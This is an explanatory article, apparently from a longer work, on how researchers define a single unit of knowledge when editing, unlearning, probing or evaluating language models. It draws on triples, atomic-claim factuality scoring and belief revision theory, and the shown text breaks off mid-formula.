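# What counts as a single piece of knowledge when editing, removing or probing language models

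## What is edited, removed and tested in a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to look up facts like the capital of Canada, and they usually get a correct answer. Four practices deal with what a model knows. Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. Unlearning changes it so that it no longer has chosen knowledge or skills. Probing tests whether it has a piece of knowledge, and capability evaluation measures what it can do. All four need a unit of knowledge, which here means whatever a study treats as one item when it edits, removes, tests or counts. The unit can be a sentence, a fact, everything about a person or a whole field such as virology. Researchers who pick different units can run much the same experiment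 and report different results.

### Weights, and why nobody can look a fact up in them

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of small processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards, has about seven billion weights.

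Suppose the training text mentions a few times that Camila's husband is Xavier. Each mention changes a great many of the model's weights by tiny amounts, and text about other people, or about French grammar, changes many of the same weights again. After training, the model completes "Camila's husband is" with "Xavier" because arithmetic over the weights makes that the most likely next word. The model has no separate entry for the marriage, as a database would.

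In late 2026 several researchers tested whether frontier AI models could tell what a network had learned by reading its weights directly, using networks far smaller than a chatbot. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three text-predicting networks of about 7.1 million weights each, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. In all 15 runs Claude's answer included the component that copies earlier text, but Claude guessed at the training language, naming English every time although only one of the networks was trained on it. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar split when they asked GPT-6 Astra to read properties off small networks. It passed all 40 tests where the weights alone settled the answer, but only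 65 of 126 where the answer depended on real data it could not see. Whether a network has learned of a marriage depends on how it responds to real text about the couple, so that question looks more like the second kind of test.

People can ask the model many questions and write down the answers. The usual format for this is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation, object. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the example (Paris, capitalOf, France), where the relation capitalOf links the entities Paris and France. An entity is a particular thing with its own identity. The object can also be a plain value, such as a birth year. A knowledge graph is a set of triples seen as a network, with entities as nodes and relations as links.

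Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built such a graph from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They asked it for triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then about every entity in its answers, and so on. After 70 days, 47.7 million calls to OpenAI's models and $6,992, they had 38.4 million triples. Much of the effort went into deciding which names meant the same thing, because a model learns from strings of letters and has no identifier for an entity. "Munich" is both a German city and a 2005 film, while the United States appeared under 128 different names, as the same researchers report in *GPTKB 2.0* (2026). They merged 2.3 million names into 1.6 million entities.

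An extraction records a model's answers, and repeating it gives a somewhat different record. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran one extraction about ancient Babylon ten times on GPT-4.1-mini, with the randomness setting at zero. Each run produced around 1,670 named entities, but on average only a third of the names found in either of two runs appeared in both. Much of the difference is wording, since 58% of the names had a very close match in meaning in the other run. Well-known entities came back more reliably than obscure ones.

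The task can matter as well as the wording. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that a model that learns a fact on one kind of task often fails to show it on another, and that distinct subsets of the weights underlie the same fact on different tasks. Someone who wants to edit what the model stores about Camila's marriage may therefore have to find several sets of weights.

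### The four practices

**Knowledge editing.** A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training text, and some of it is wrong. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Editing is meant to correct one thing without retraining. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, describe an edit as replacing the object in an existing triple. When the footballer Lionel Messi changes clubs, (Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain) becomes (Messi, team, Inter Miami). They distinguish this from injecting a fact that the model did not have, as when a person gains a sibling and keeps the existing ones. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that editing in practice is more modest than either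 description suggests. A developer takes one prompt that stands for the triple, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", and changes the model, usually by adjusting its weights, until it completes that prompt as intended. The developer hopes that the change will carry over to other wordings and to dependent facts (the dependent changes are called ripple effects), and that unrelated knowledge will stay the same.

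**Unlearning.** The demand for unlearning is largely legal. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and starts from the classical definition, in which the unit is a training record. Unlearning is exact if the changed weights have the same probability distribution as weights obtained by retraining on the training data *D* without the records to be removed, *D<sub>f</sub>*. (The definition compares distributions because training involves chance.) This definition often can't be applied to language models. Camila's marriage, for example, may occur in documents that nobody can list, so people instead ask for a fact, a person or an ability to be removed,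 and somebody has to decide what that covers. The survey also separates unlearning from suppression, where the model withholds an answer that an attacker may still be able to recover. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, some methods called unlearning aim to remove the knowledge and others aim only to control behaviour.

**Probing.** Anyone editing or removing a fact needs to probe the model twice, first to check that it has the fact and then to see what happened to it. Probes are commonly sentences with a gap. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) uses templates such as "In {}, the official language is", fills in a country such as France or Egypt, and checks the model's next word. Other probes read the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a text, instead of the answer. With both kinds, testers find only what they thought to look for, a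 complaint that Giordano and Razniewski make about ready-made question sets. Probing is also used for purposes other than editing and removal. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts 1,400 factual questions to models whose makers do not publish their size, and estimates the number of weights from how much the models know.

**Capability evaluation** tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can write working software or help with a laboratory procedure. Developers and governments use the results to judge risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Testers often infer skill from knowledge, which is convenient but somewhat unreliable, because a model can pass an examination on pathogens and still be of little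 help in the laboratory. For example, a widely used test called WMDP consists of expert-written questions on hazardous topics, and Xu and colleagues point out that it measures hazardous knowledge, not harmful action.

### One family, counted three ways

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, wanted to study how facts depend on one another, but found existing collections of real facts too incomplete. Some listed country A as a neighbour of country B but did not list B as a neighbour of A. So they invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 details such as birthplaces and jobs, and trained models on these facts. Three of these facts are that Camila's husband is Xavier, that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and that Camila's child is Wyatt.

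It is surprisingly hard to say how many facts that is. Each relation has an inverse, and someone who writes both directions down gets six triples:

| Statement | Triple | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Camila and Xavier are married | (Camila, husband, Xavier) | (Xavier, wife, Camila) |
| Xavier is Wyatt's father | (Wyatt, father, Xavier) | (Xavier, child, Wyatt) |
| Camila is Wyatt's mother | (Camila, child, Wyatt) | (Wyatt, mother, Camila) |

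Most people would say that the two triples in a row are one fact in two wordings, which brings the count down to three. That count is risky for a model, which may complete one wording correctly and fail on the other. Cohen and colleagues test for this. After an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling called Nicholas, they check whether the model also names Prince as a sibling of Nicholas.

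The count drops to two for anyone who leaves out what the rest implies. Wu and colleagues write the rule like this, with ∧ for "and":

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

If Camila is married to Xavier and Xavier is Wyatt's father, then "Wyatt is Camila's child" can be inferred and doesn't need to be stored separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* similarly counts an association between an entity and a value as a fact only if the value cannot be derived, computed or inferred from other known facts. The year an organisation was founded qualifies. Even if a reader narrows it down to the five centuries or so since 1500, about 500 possibilities remain, so identifying the year still takes roughly 9 bits of information.

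The count of two assumes that a husband's child is also his wife's. This can be false in real families. If Wyatt comes from an earlier marriage of Xavier's, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. Wu and colleagues state the rule without exceptions. This does little harm in an invented family where the rule holds, so the example will keep to it from here on, but applying it to real people could identify the wrong mother. The rule also doesn't settle which two facts are basic. If we instead assume that a wife's child is also her husband's, we can infer Wyatt's father from the marriage and Wyatt's mother.

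The three ways of counting give different results for the same edit. Suppose a method removes the triple (Camila, child, Wyatt) from the model and changes nothing else. Counted in triples, one item of six is gone. If both directions count as one fact, that fact is only half removed, since the model can still output the name of Wyatt's mother. If only facts that cannot be derived count, the model has lost nothing, because the removed triple follows from the marriage and the father, which the model still has.

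### Six candidate units

Triples are only one of the units in use. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most unlearning requests concern specific passages of text, and a growing share concern an entity, which is harder to unlearn because the facts about an entity are connected. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) defines an entity as the complete set of facts associated with it. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) distinguishes between removing a node from the knowledge graph and removing its links. If Camila's node is removed, the model must stop producing her name under relevant prompts; if her links are removed, it must stop producing Xavier or Wyatt even when the question mentions her. The broadest targets are whole fields, and skills such as using a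 particular software tool, which Xu and colleagues list among the things that researchers have tried to make a model unlearn.

| Unit | One item, in the family example | Practice that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| String | A sentence about the marriage, word for word as in a training document | Unlearning of private or copyrighted text |
| Triple | (Camila, husband, Xavier) | Knowledge editing; probing with templates |
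| Entity | Everything about Camila | Unlearning of a person, book or other subject |
| Fact with its consequences | The marriage and whatever follows from it | Tests of ripple effects; unlearning that also blocks inference |
| Field | All knowledge about family relationships | Unlearning of hazardous subjects |
| Skill | Working out how two people are related | Capability evaluation; unlearning of an ability |

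These units are not neatly nested. The marriage is a fact about both Camila and Xavier, so whoever removes everything about Camila also removes something about Xavier, and has to decide whether that is damage or part of the task. A model can lose every sentence about this family and still be able to work out how people are related. It can also reproduce a sentence word for word but fail to answer a question about it.

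People rarely specify which row of the table their request refers to. "Make the model forget that Wyatt is Camila's child" could refer to a sentence in a leaked document, a single triple in one or both directions, or any information from which a stranger could work out the relationship. Before choosing a method or a test, the person who receives the request has to decide what the single item is and which other statements must change with it or stay as they are.

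## Writing the knowledge down: triples, sentences and atomic claims

After choosing Camila's marriage as the item, someone still has to write it in a form that a program can use. People who edit or probe models mostly use triples, while those who check long answers for mistakes mostly use atomic claims, short statements that they treat as too small to split further. Each form loses something, and the same sentence can score 50% or 75% depending on how finely someone splits it into atomic claims.

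### Why researchers like triples

Triples are popular partly because so many already exist. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, stores facts in roughly this form and gives every entity its own number, which distinguishes Munich the city from "Munich" the film. Even Hase and colleagues, who criticise much of current editing practice, used entities and relations from Wikidata to build an artificial world for testing edits.

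Triples also make testing easy to automate. With one template per relation, a program can produce thousands of test sentences and check the model's answers against the objects of the triples. If the model wrote a paragraph about Camila's marriage instead, a person or a second model would have to grade it.

This works well for something like a year of birth, which has one precise answer that never changes. Many relations aren't like that.

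### Where triples fail

A triple may record only one of several right answers. CounterFact, a set of facts for testing edits, includes a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession for which the only accepted answer is "actor". Hase and colleagues point out that a Google search lists 13 professions for him. A model that answers "producer" is marked wrong, even though Hanks is one. If a developer changes the answer to "doctor", the triple doesn't show whether Hanks is now a doctor as well as an actor or has given up acting. Testers can accept any answer from a list, but someone has to make sure the list is complete. They can also keep only relations with a single answer, but that rules out children, siblings and most people's jobs.

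A vague claim can fit easily into a triple, so writing a claim as a triple doesn't show whether it is vague. One dataset that researchers have used for editing contains the claim "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", labeled "true", which can be written as (half of Americans, live, paycheck to paycheck). Hase and colleagues ask whether this includes someone who has $20 left after expenses, or $100, or $1,000, and whether holidays count as expenses. They think a model could reasonably dispute that such a claim is simply true or false, but a test that expects one fixed answer would mark that response as a mistake.

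Some facts hold only for a time, but a triple has no place for a year. Lionel Messi played for Paris Saint-Germain from 2021 to 2023. After a developer replaces the club with Inter Miami, the model should presumably still answer "Paris Saint-Germain" to a question about 2022. A developer who tests only the current club wouldn't notice if the edit had changed that answer too.

Triples can lose information when a fact has more than two participants. Suppose Camila teaches Wyatt chess and teaches Xavier the piano. We could write this as four triples: (Camila, teaches, Wyatt), (Camila, teaches, Xavier), (Camila, teaches, chess) and (Camila, teaches, piano). All four are true, but a reader can't tell from them who is learning which.

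### Qualifiers

Wikidata handles the last two problems with qualifiers, which are pairs of a label and a value attached to a triple. A fact with *m* qualifiers looks like this, where each *q* is a label and each *v* its value:

((subject, relation, object), {(*q*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>1</sub>), …, (*q<sub>m</sub>*, *v<sub>m</sub>*)})

Messi's earlier club becomes ((Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain), {(start, 2021), (end, 2023)}), and the chess lessons become ((Camila, teaches, Wyatt), {(subject taught, chess)}).

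*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses this structure to check texts for errors. One example is a sentence that gives France a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, an older system that uses only triples, turns this sentence into three triples, two of which have "France's population of 64.5 million" as their subject. These keep the year and the exclusion, but a database is unlikely to contain such an odd entity. The population figure also appears in all three triples, so one wrong number could make them all wrong. With qualifiers, the figure appears once, and the year and the exclusion are attached to it.

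Facts that need qualifiers are common. When Liu and colleagues ran their system, TriQua, on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, 44% of the extracted facts had at least one qualifier. On 200 longer answers about subjects such as business and virology, TriQua extracted 10,032 facts and RefChecker extracted 5,198. A judge model classified about 7% of RefChecker's triples as not following from the text, compared with 1.5% of TriQua's facts.

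Under Wikidata's convention, a qualifier can modify only the triple, not another qualifier, so it can't express a condition on a condition. Qualifiers also help little when several answers are true at once, as with Tom Hanks's professions, or when a claim is vague and nobody has defined its terms. And since developers usually edit a model through a prompt, they would have to include the qualifier in the prompt's wording, for example "In 2022, Messi played for".

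### Atomic claims in long texts

Long answers aren't written as triples, and most current methods for checking them derive from FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A program splits a biography into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into short claims. Another model then compares each claim with passages from a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of claims the source supports.

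Later systems changed what counts as a claim. SAFE (2024) replaces vague references such as "he" with names and adds a check for relevance. VeriScore (2024) keeps only verifiable claims and uses neighbouring sentences to preserve each claim's context. VeriScore's developers objected that SAFE's relevance check also threw out many verifiable claims.

Leaving in irrelevant claims can also inflate factuality scores. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training models to be more accurate in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. When they filtered out claims irrelevant to the question, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. In an extreme case described in *Core* (2024), a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score.

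The usual definition of an atomic claim is still close to FActScore's. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information", but this definition doesn't specify how much information counts as one piece.

### How small is one piece?

Researchers usually answer that question in their instructions to the model that does the splitting, and two papers from 2026 give opposite answers.

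In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) want a model to replace low-confidence details with vaguer ones, such as an exact date of birth with a decade. This requires isolating each detail, so they ask for claims that are "as fine-grained as possible". For example, "Jennifer Coolidge is an American actress" becomes two claims, one about her nationality and one about her profession.

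*PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) builds a store of facts for a personal assistant that should notice when a request clashes with the user's other plans. It also requires indivisible units, but says this does not mean "the shortest possible text fragment". Details that belong to one assertion stay together, and a scheduled event keeps its full date and time. This makes sense for an assistant that looks up facts one by one, because if it found only that an exam starts at 19:00, without the date, it couldn't tell whether the exam clashed with anything.

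*The Warrant Gap* (2026) requires every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in some claim, with nothing added. This prevents omissions but doesn't set how much a single claim should contain. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) treats every sentence as one atomic fact, because having a large model split sentences is expensive.

Even a strict instruction leaves much undecided about what counts as one claim. In one of the examples that Goren and colleagues show the model, separate claims cover Coolidge's "several accolades", her Golden Globe and her two Emmys, although the first claim more or less follows from the other two. Another of their examples leaves "Warsaw, Poland" unsplit.

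In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) tested how well people and language models agree when they follow the same detailed guidelines for splitting text into facts. Agreement on German administrative documents varied widely, even after several revisions of the guidelines. Many of the disagreements were about conditions and about sentences with "and", such as whether "The dog was brown and very tall" is one fact or two. Two people independently annotated only three of the documents, so the evidence about human disagreement is thin, but seven models also disagreed across 800 documents. Schmidt and colleagues think part of the problem is a trade-off between keeping claims short and making them understandable on their own.

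### One wrong place of death

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and died in Paris in 1934" shows how the splitting rule affects a score. Its only error is Paris, since Curie died in a sanatorium in the French Alps.

| Splitting rule | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sentence whole | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| One claim per event | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Separate claims for place and year | 4 | 3 | 75% |
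| The same, plus "Curie was born" and "Curie died" | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The sentence and the mistake are the same in every row. Splitting the sentence into more claims raises the score here because the mistake affects only one detail. If the year of death were also wrong, the sentence would score 50% whether it was split into two claims or four.

Finer splitting can also count the same mistake more than once. Wanner and colleagues noticed that some splitting methods produce overlapping claims, each adding a little to the one before. Such a method might turn the second half of the sentence into "Curie died in Paris" and "Curie died in Paris in 1934". Both are false, so the sentence now has four claims and again only 50% of them are true.

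The share of supported claims, called factual precision, rewards a model for saying very little. Many researchers therefore combine it with a measure of how much the model got right. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the formulas. If a text has *n* claims, of which *S* are supported, then

precision *P* = *S* / *n*

recall *R<sub>K</sub>* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2 *P* *R<sub>K</sub>* / (*P* + *R<sub>K</sub>*)

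where *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for detail. F1@*K* is zero if nothing is supported.

With a fixed *K*, the splitting rule matters even more. When *K* is 4, splitting the Curie sentence into two claims gives a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/4, so its F1@4 is 33%. Splitting it into four claims gives 3/4 for both, so its F1@4 is 75%. Setting *K* to the median number of claims, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do, reduces this effect if the researcher recalculates the median for each splitting rule. It doesn't stop padding, because ten copies of "Biden is a human" also raise recall unless the program removes duplicates.

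### How far scores move in practice

In the most direct measurement, Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models from 2023 or earlier, and split the same texts into claims in seven ways. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of the range in FActScore comes from one method based on a grammatical parser, which produced nonsense such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without that method, the average scores range from 33.0% to 35.3%.

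This spread is smaller than you might expect from the Curie example. The coarsest and finest methods have the same average, 33.0%, although the finest produces twice as many claims. Scores for individual models varied more than the average did. GPT-4's biographies scored 56.1% with one method and 51.1% with the finest.

The choice of splitter can also change how models rank. Vicuna 7B scored higher than the larger Vicuna 13B under five of the seven methods, including FActScore's own, but the larger model came out ahead when Wanner and colleagues gave FActScore's splitter fewer worked examples. After they removed every claim that the original sentence didn't support, the larger model led under all seven. Refusals may explain some of this, because the collection includes answers such as "I don't have any information on" a person, and the splitters turned these into claims as well. Most other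 models kept roughly the same order, so the choice of splitter mainly affects the ranking of models whose scores are close.

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with models from 2026. They kept the extracted facts the same and changed only how they counted them. With their main model, the scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points when a triple and each of its qualifiers counted separately, and by 9.2 points when they counted together as one item. Separate counting came closer to the human scores with all five models they tried. This doesn't show that separate counting is right in general, because the human scores were themselves percentages of small atomic facts.

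A gap of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is more accurate, unless both papers used the same splitting rule, evidence and judge. Amatya and colleagues found that the source of evidence, the choice of *K* and the judge model each changed the results more than any of the five training methods they compared.

### Choosing a form for the task

A plain triple is a good choice for editing or probing a fact with one precise and lasting answer. For a marriage, a job or a footballer's club, it is safer to add the dates as qualifiers, even if they appear only in the wording of the test questions. If someone asks a developer to remove a leaked document or a copyrighted passage, the item has to be the text itself, because a triple does not preserve the wording that the request is about.

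Atomic claims are most useful for long answers, where the reader wants to know which part is wrong. *CREDENCE* (2026) argues that a checker who judges a whole statement at once can overlook one false part if the evidence strongly supports the others. For short statements, the benefit of splitting is much less clear. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting statements into two to four claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and multiplied the cost by two to four. Liu and colleagues, whose own system depends on splitting, got their best results on short statements without it. Their F1, an overall accuracy measure, was 86.2% without splitting and 85.9% with it for one model, and 87.6% and 83.5% for another. One reason was that their system rejected a whole statement if any part of it failed.

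Splitting claims also requires suitable evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results on a collection that had separate evidence for each smaller claim. When the checker saw the same evidence for every claim, the gain disappeared, and on another collection the results got worse.

How finely to split a text into claims depends on how the claims will be used. Someone who wants to find and replace a single doubtful detail in a text about Camila needs the place and date of her wedding as separate claims. If the facts are being stored for later retrieval, the place and date should stay together and every entry should include her name, because a reader who retrieves only "she married him in June" can't tell who married whom.

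## Deciding which consequences belong to a fact

Other statements depend on the fact that Camila is married, however that fact is worded. If an editor removes it, there may be no reason left to think that Wyatt is her child. The editor has to decide whether Wyatt's parentage is part of the same fact or a separate one that should stay.

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s under the name belief revision. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) starts with a database of four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. A program can infer that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one entry has to be removed, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

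### Closed sets and bases

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision, now called AGM after their initials, in 1985. They represent a person's beliefs as a deductively closed set *K*, which means that *K* equals Cn(*K*), the set of all its logical consequences. Giving up a belief *p* turns *K* into a smaller closed set without *p*. To correct a belief, we give up whatever contradicts the new statement, then add the statement and everything that now follows.

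Facts are hard to count in a logically closed set of beliefs, which contains everything its members imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the example of someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. The closed set also contains "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" and endlessly many statements like it. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore interprets a closed set as what people are committed to believing, whether or not they have drawn the conclusions.

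Sven Ove Hansson defends an alternative, the belief base, which is a set of sentences that normally leaves out its consequences. We still believe what follows from the base, but we automatically stop believing a consequence once the base no longer implies it.

The choice of base affects what is lost when someone gives up a belief. Let *p* be "Camila's husband is Xavier" and *q* be "Wyatt's father is Xavier". One person stores two sentences, {*p*, *q*}, and another stores a single sentence, {*p* ∧ *q*}. They believe the same things, because *p* and *q* together imply *p* ∧ *q*, which implies each of them. Now both give up *p*, keeping as many stored sentences as they can without the remaining ones implying *p*. The first person keeps *q*, but the second has to drop their only sentence, because it implies *p*, and so loses *q* too.

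A closed set can't record this difference, since both bases have the same closure. AGM needs an extra rule for choosing what to keep. If *p* and *q* are the only facts involved, giving up *p* has three possible results: we keep *q*, keep only "*p* and *q* are both true or both false", or keep only "if *p*, then *q*".

In an example from the encyclopedia, the belief base determines whether someone ends up believing a statement or its opposite. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Both expect Smith to vote for the subsidy. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. Similarly, two developers could agree on everything a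 model should answer today but disagree about what it should answer after an edit.

AGM also requires that if you give up a belief and then add it back, all your original beliefs return. This is the theory's most disputed requirement. Suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then find out that the book was a novel and give up the belief that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells you that she had a child. Under AGM you must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, because the closed set still contains two trivial consequences of your old beliefs, "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" and the same for a daughter. A base that contained only the two original sentences would not keep these conditionals, so learning that she had a child would restore neither belief. Anyone who removes private facts from a model would prefer this second result, because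 otherwise one harmless hint could restore all of them. Hansson (1992), in *In defense of base contraction*, considers the ability to handle repeated changes the most important advantage of bases.

The boundary also depends on why the fact is changing. Belief revision theorists distinguish between learning that we were wrong and learning that the world has changed. Suppose a developer replaces Xavier with Pedro as Camila's husband, so the new triple is (Camila, husband, Pedro). If Xavier was never her husband, we lose our reason for thinking that Wyatt is her child. But if she divorced Xavier last year and then married Pedro, Wyatt is still her child, even though the new triple is the same in both cases.

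### Can we separate one belief from the rest?

A base is a list of separate sentences, and some philosophers doubt that beliefs can be listed like this. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued against the idea that each meaningful statement can be translated by itself into terms for immediate experience. In Quine's view, we test our beliefs against experience as a group. After a surprising observation, we have to change some belief, but we can keep almost any particular one if we change enough of the others. Quine later described beliefs as a web, in which the central ones are harder to overturn than those at the edge.

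In a 1983 chapter called *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stephen Stich describes Mrs. T, an elderly woman with failing memory who could still say that President McKinley was assassinated but couldn't say whether he was dead. Most people hesitate to say that she still believed he was assassinated. Stich concludes that how we describe a belief depends partly on the person's other beliefs. The same puzzle arises if a language model completes "Camila's husband is" with "Xavier" and then denies that Camila is married.

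In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, a paper on how neural networks store what they learn, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that everyday psychology assumes what they call propositional modularity. This means that each belief is a separate state with its own meaning, and that it can cause other beliefs and actions. For example, we can say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. We can also ask which belief led to a conclusion. A detective who thinks the butler is lying may have reasoned from the fact that the hotel was closed, the fact that the train wasn't running, or both.

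They then built a network that seems to violate this assumption. Network A judged 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They encoded each statement as 16 bits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, which passed through four hidden units to a single output. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. Since every answer depended on many of the same weights, they could find no part of the network that stood for "Dogs have fur". They trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Many of the weights differed between the two networks, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the added statement.

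Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs in the everyday sense don't exist, but they don't claim that it does. Comparing two separately trained networks also can't show whether someone could add one statement to an existing network, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even after training on identical statements.

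One objection is that each statement produces its own pattern of activity in the four hidden units, and this pattern could be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the pattern exists only while the network is processing the statement, whereas people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them. The network's tendency to produce the pattern lasts, but the tendencies for all the statements depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way to tell which tendencies contributed to an answer and which did not.

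Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that a state can be a cause even if it is spread across a whole network. Geneticists treat the sickle cell gene as one thing with a distinct effect, although its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Egan also cites a simple network built by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over many weights. Bogdan similarly denies that everyday psychology is committed to any particular architecture of the mind.

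Egan also points out that even in everyday psychology, nobody loses exactly one belief. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Someone who asks to edit a single fact is therefore asking for a small group of changes.

Egan's reply answers the argument about causes, but we need experiments to find out whether anyone can separate facts in a large language model. Researchers have looked for single facts in these models' activations. They can also edit one fact and check what happens to the others.

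### What should follow from an edit?

Such a check needs a list of what should have changed. Hase and colleagues describe 12 open problems with model editing, several of which concern this list.

The right conclusion to draw from a fact depends on what else the model believes. In a well-known puzzle, a green apple counts as evidence that all ravens are black, because "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects are still unseen. If every raven so far was black and the apple is the last unseen object, it settles the question, but if billions of objects remain, it is very weak evidence. Two rational people who disagree about how many objects remain can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple. Likewise, a tester who doesn't know a model's background beliefs can't tell whether a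 surprising answer is a mistake.

An edit may also be compatible with several possible worlds. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from some third country. Hase and colleagues see no clear answer to what probability the model should then assign to Obama being American. Denials often cause this difficulty. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new home could be in many places.

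Edits also come without a source, evidence or other context. An edit might change the Space Needle's location to London, for example. A person told that the tower is in London might wonder whether someone had moved it or whether the speaker was joking, and would draw different conclusions in each case.

Even the line between related and unrelated facts depends on the standard. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) sorts test statements by their logical relation to the edited one. "A viper is a vertebrate" implies "A viper has a brain" but is neutral towards "A viper is venomous", so an edit to the first statement should leave the one about venom unchanged. The 2024 paper uses probabilities instead. If we learn that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, we should change our estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, although it is hard to say by how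 much. The same change in a model's answer could therefore count as damage by the logical standard and as correct reasoning by the probabilistic one.

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs to revise. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text serve to match that text, whether or not it is true, so they may not be beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers could turn them into beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but finds it misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs.

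Hase and colleagues leave the question open. A model might imitate many authors with different beliefs, which would make it unclear whose belief an edit changes. Or it might be more like a database, in which case the people who maintain it would be responsible for any contradictions. Even if a model has its own beliefs, a few training steps on one sentence may not engage any ability it has to revise them.

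### Comparing edits with exact answers

To avoid these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate what a rational reader should believe after each edit. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and generated a text of 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) containing 100,000 true facts. They linked ten relations in five pairs, so that one fact made another more likely. For example, where people studied affected their probable occupation. They deliberately made the text noisy, so it sometimes gave different answers for the same fact.

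They trained a language model with 83 million weights on this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model, which calculates probabilities from counts. If the text names school *u* as a person's school *n<sub>u</sub>* times, then

P(school = *u*) = (1 + *n<sub>u</sub>*) / (sum of 1 + *n* over all possible answers)

The probability of a job combines the possible schools:

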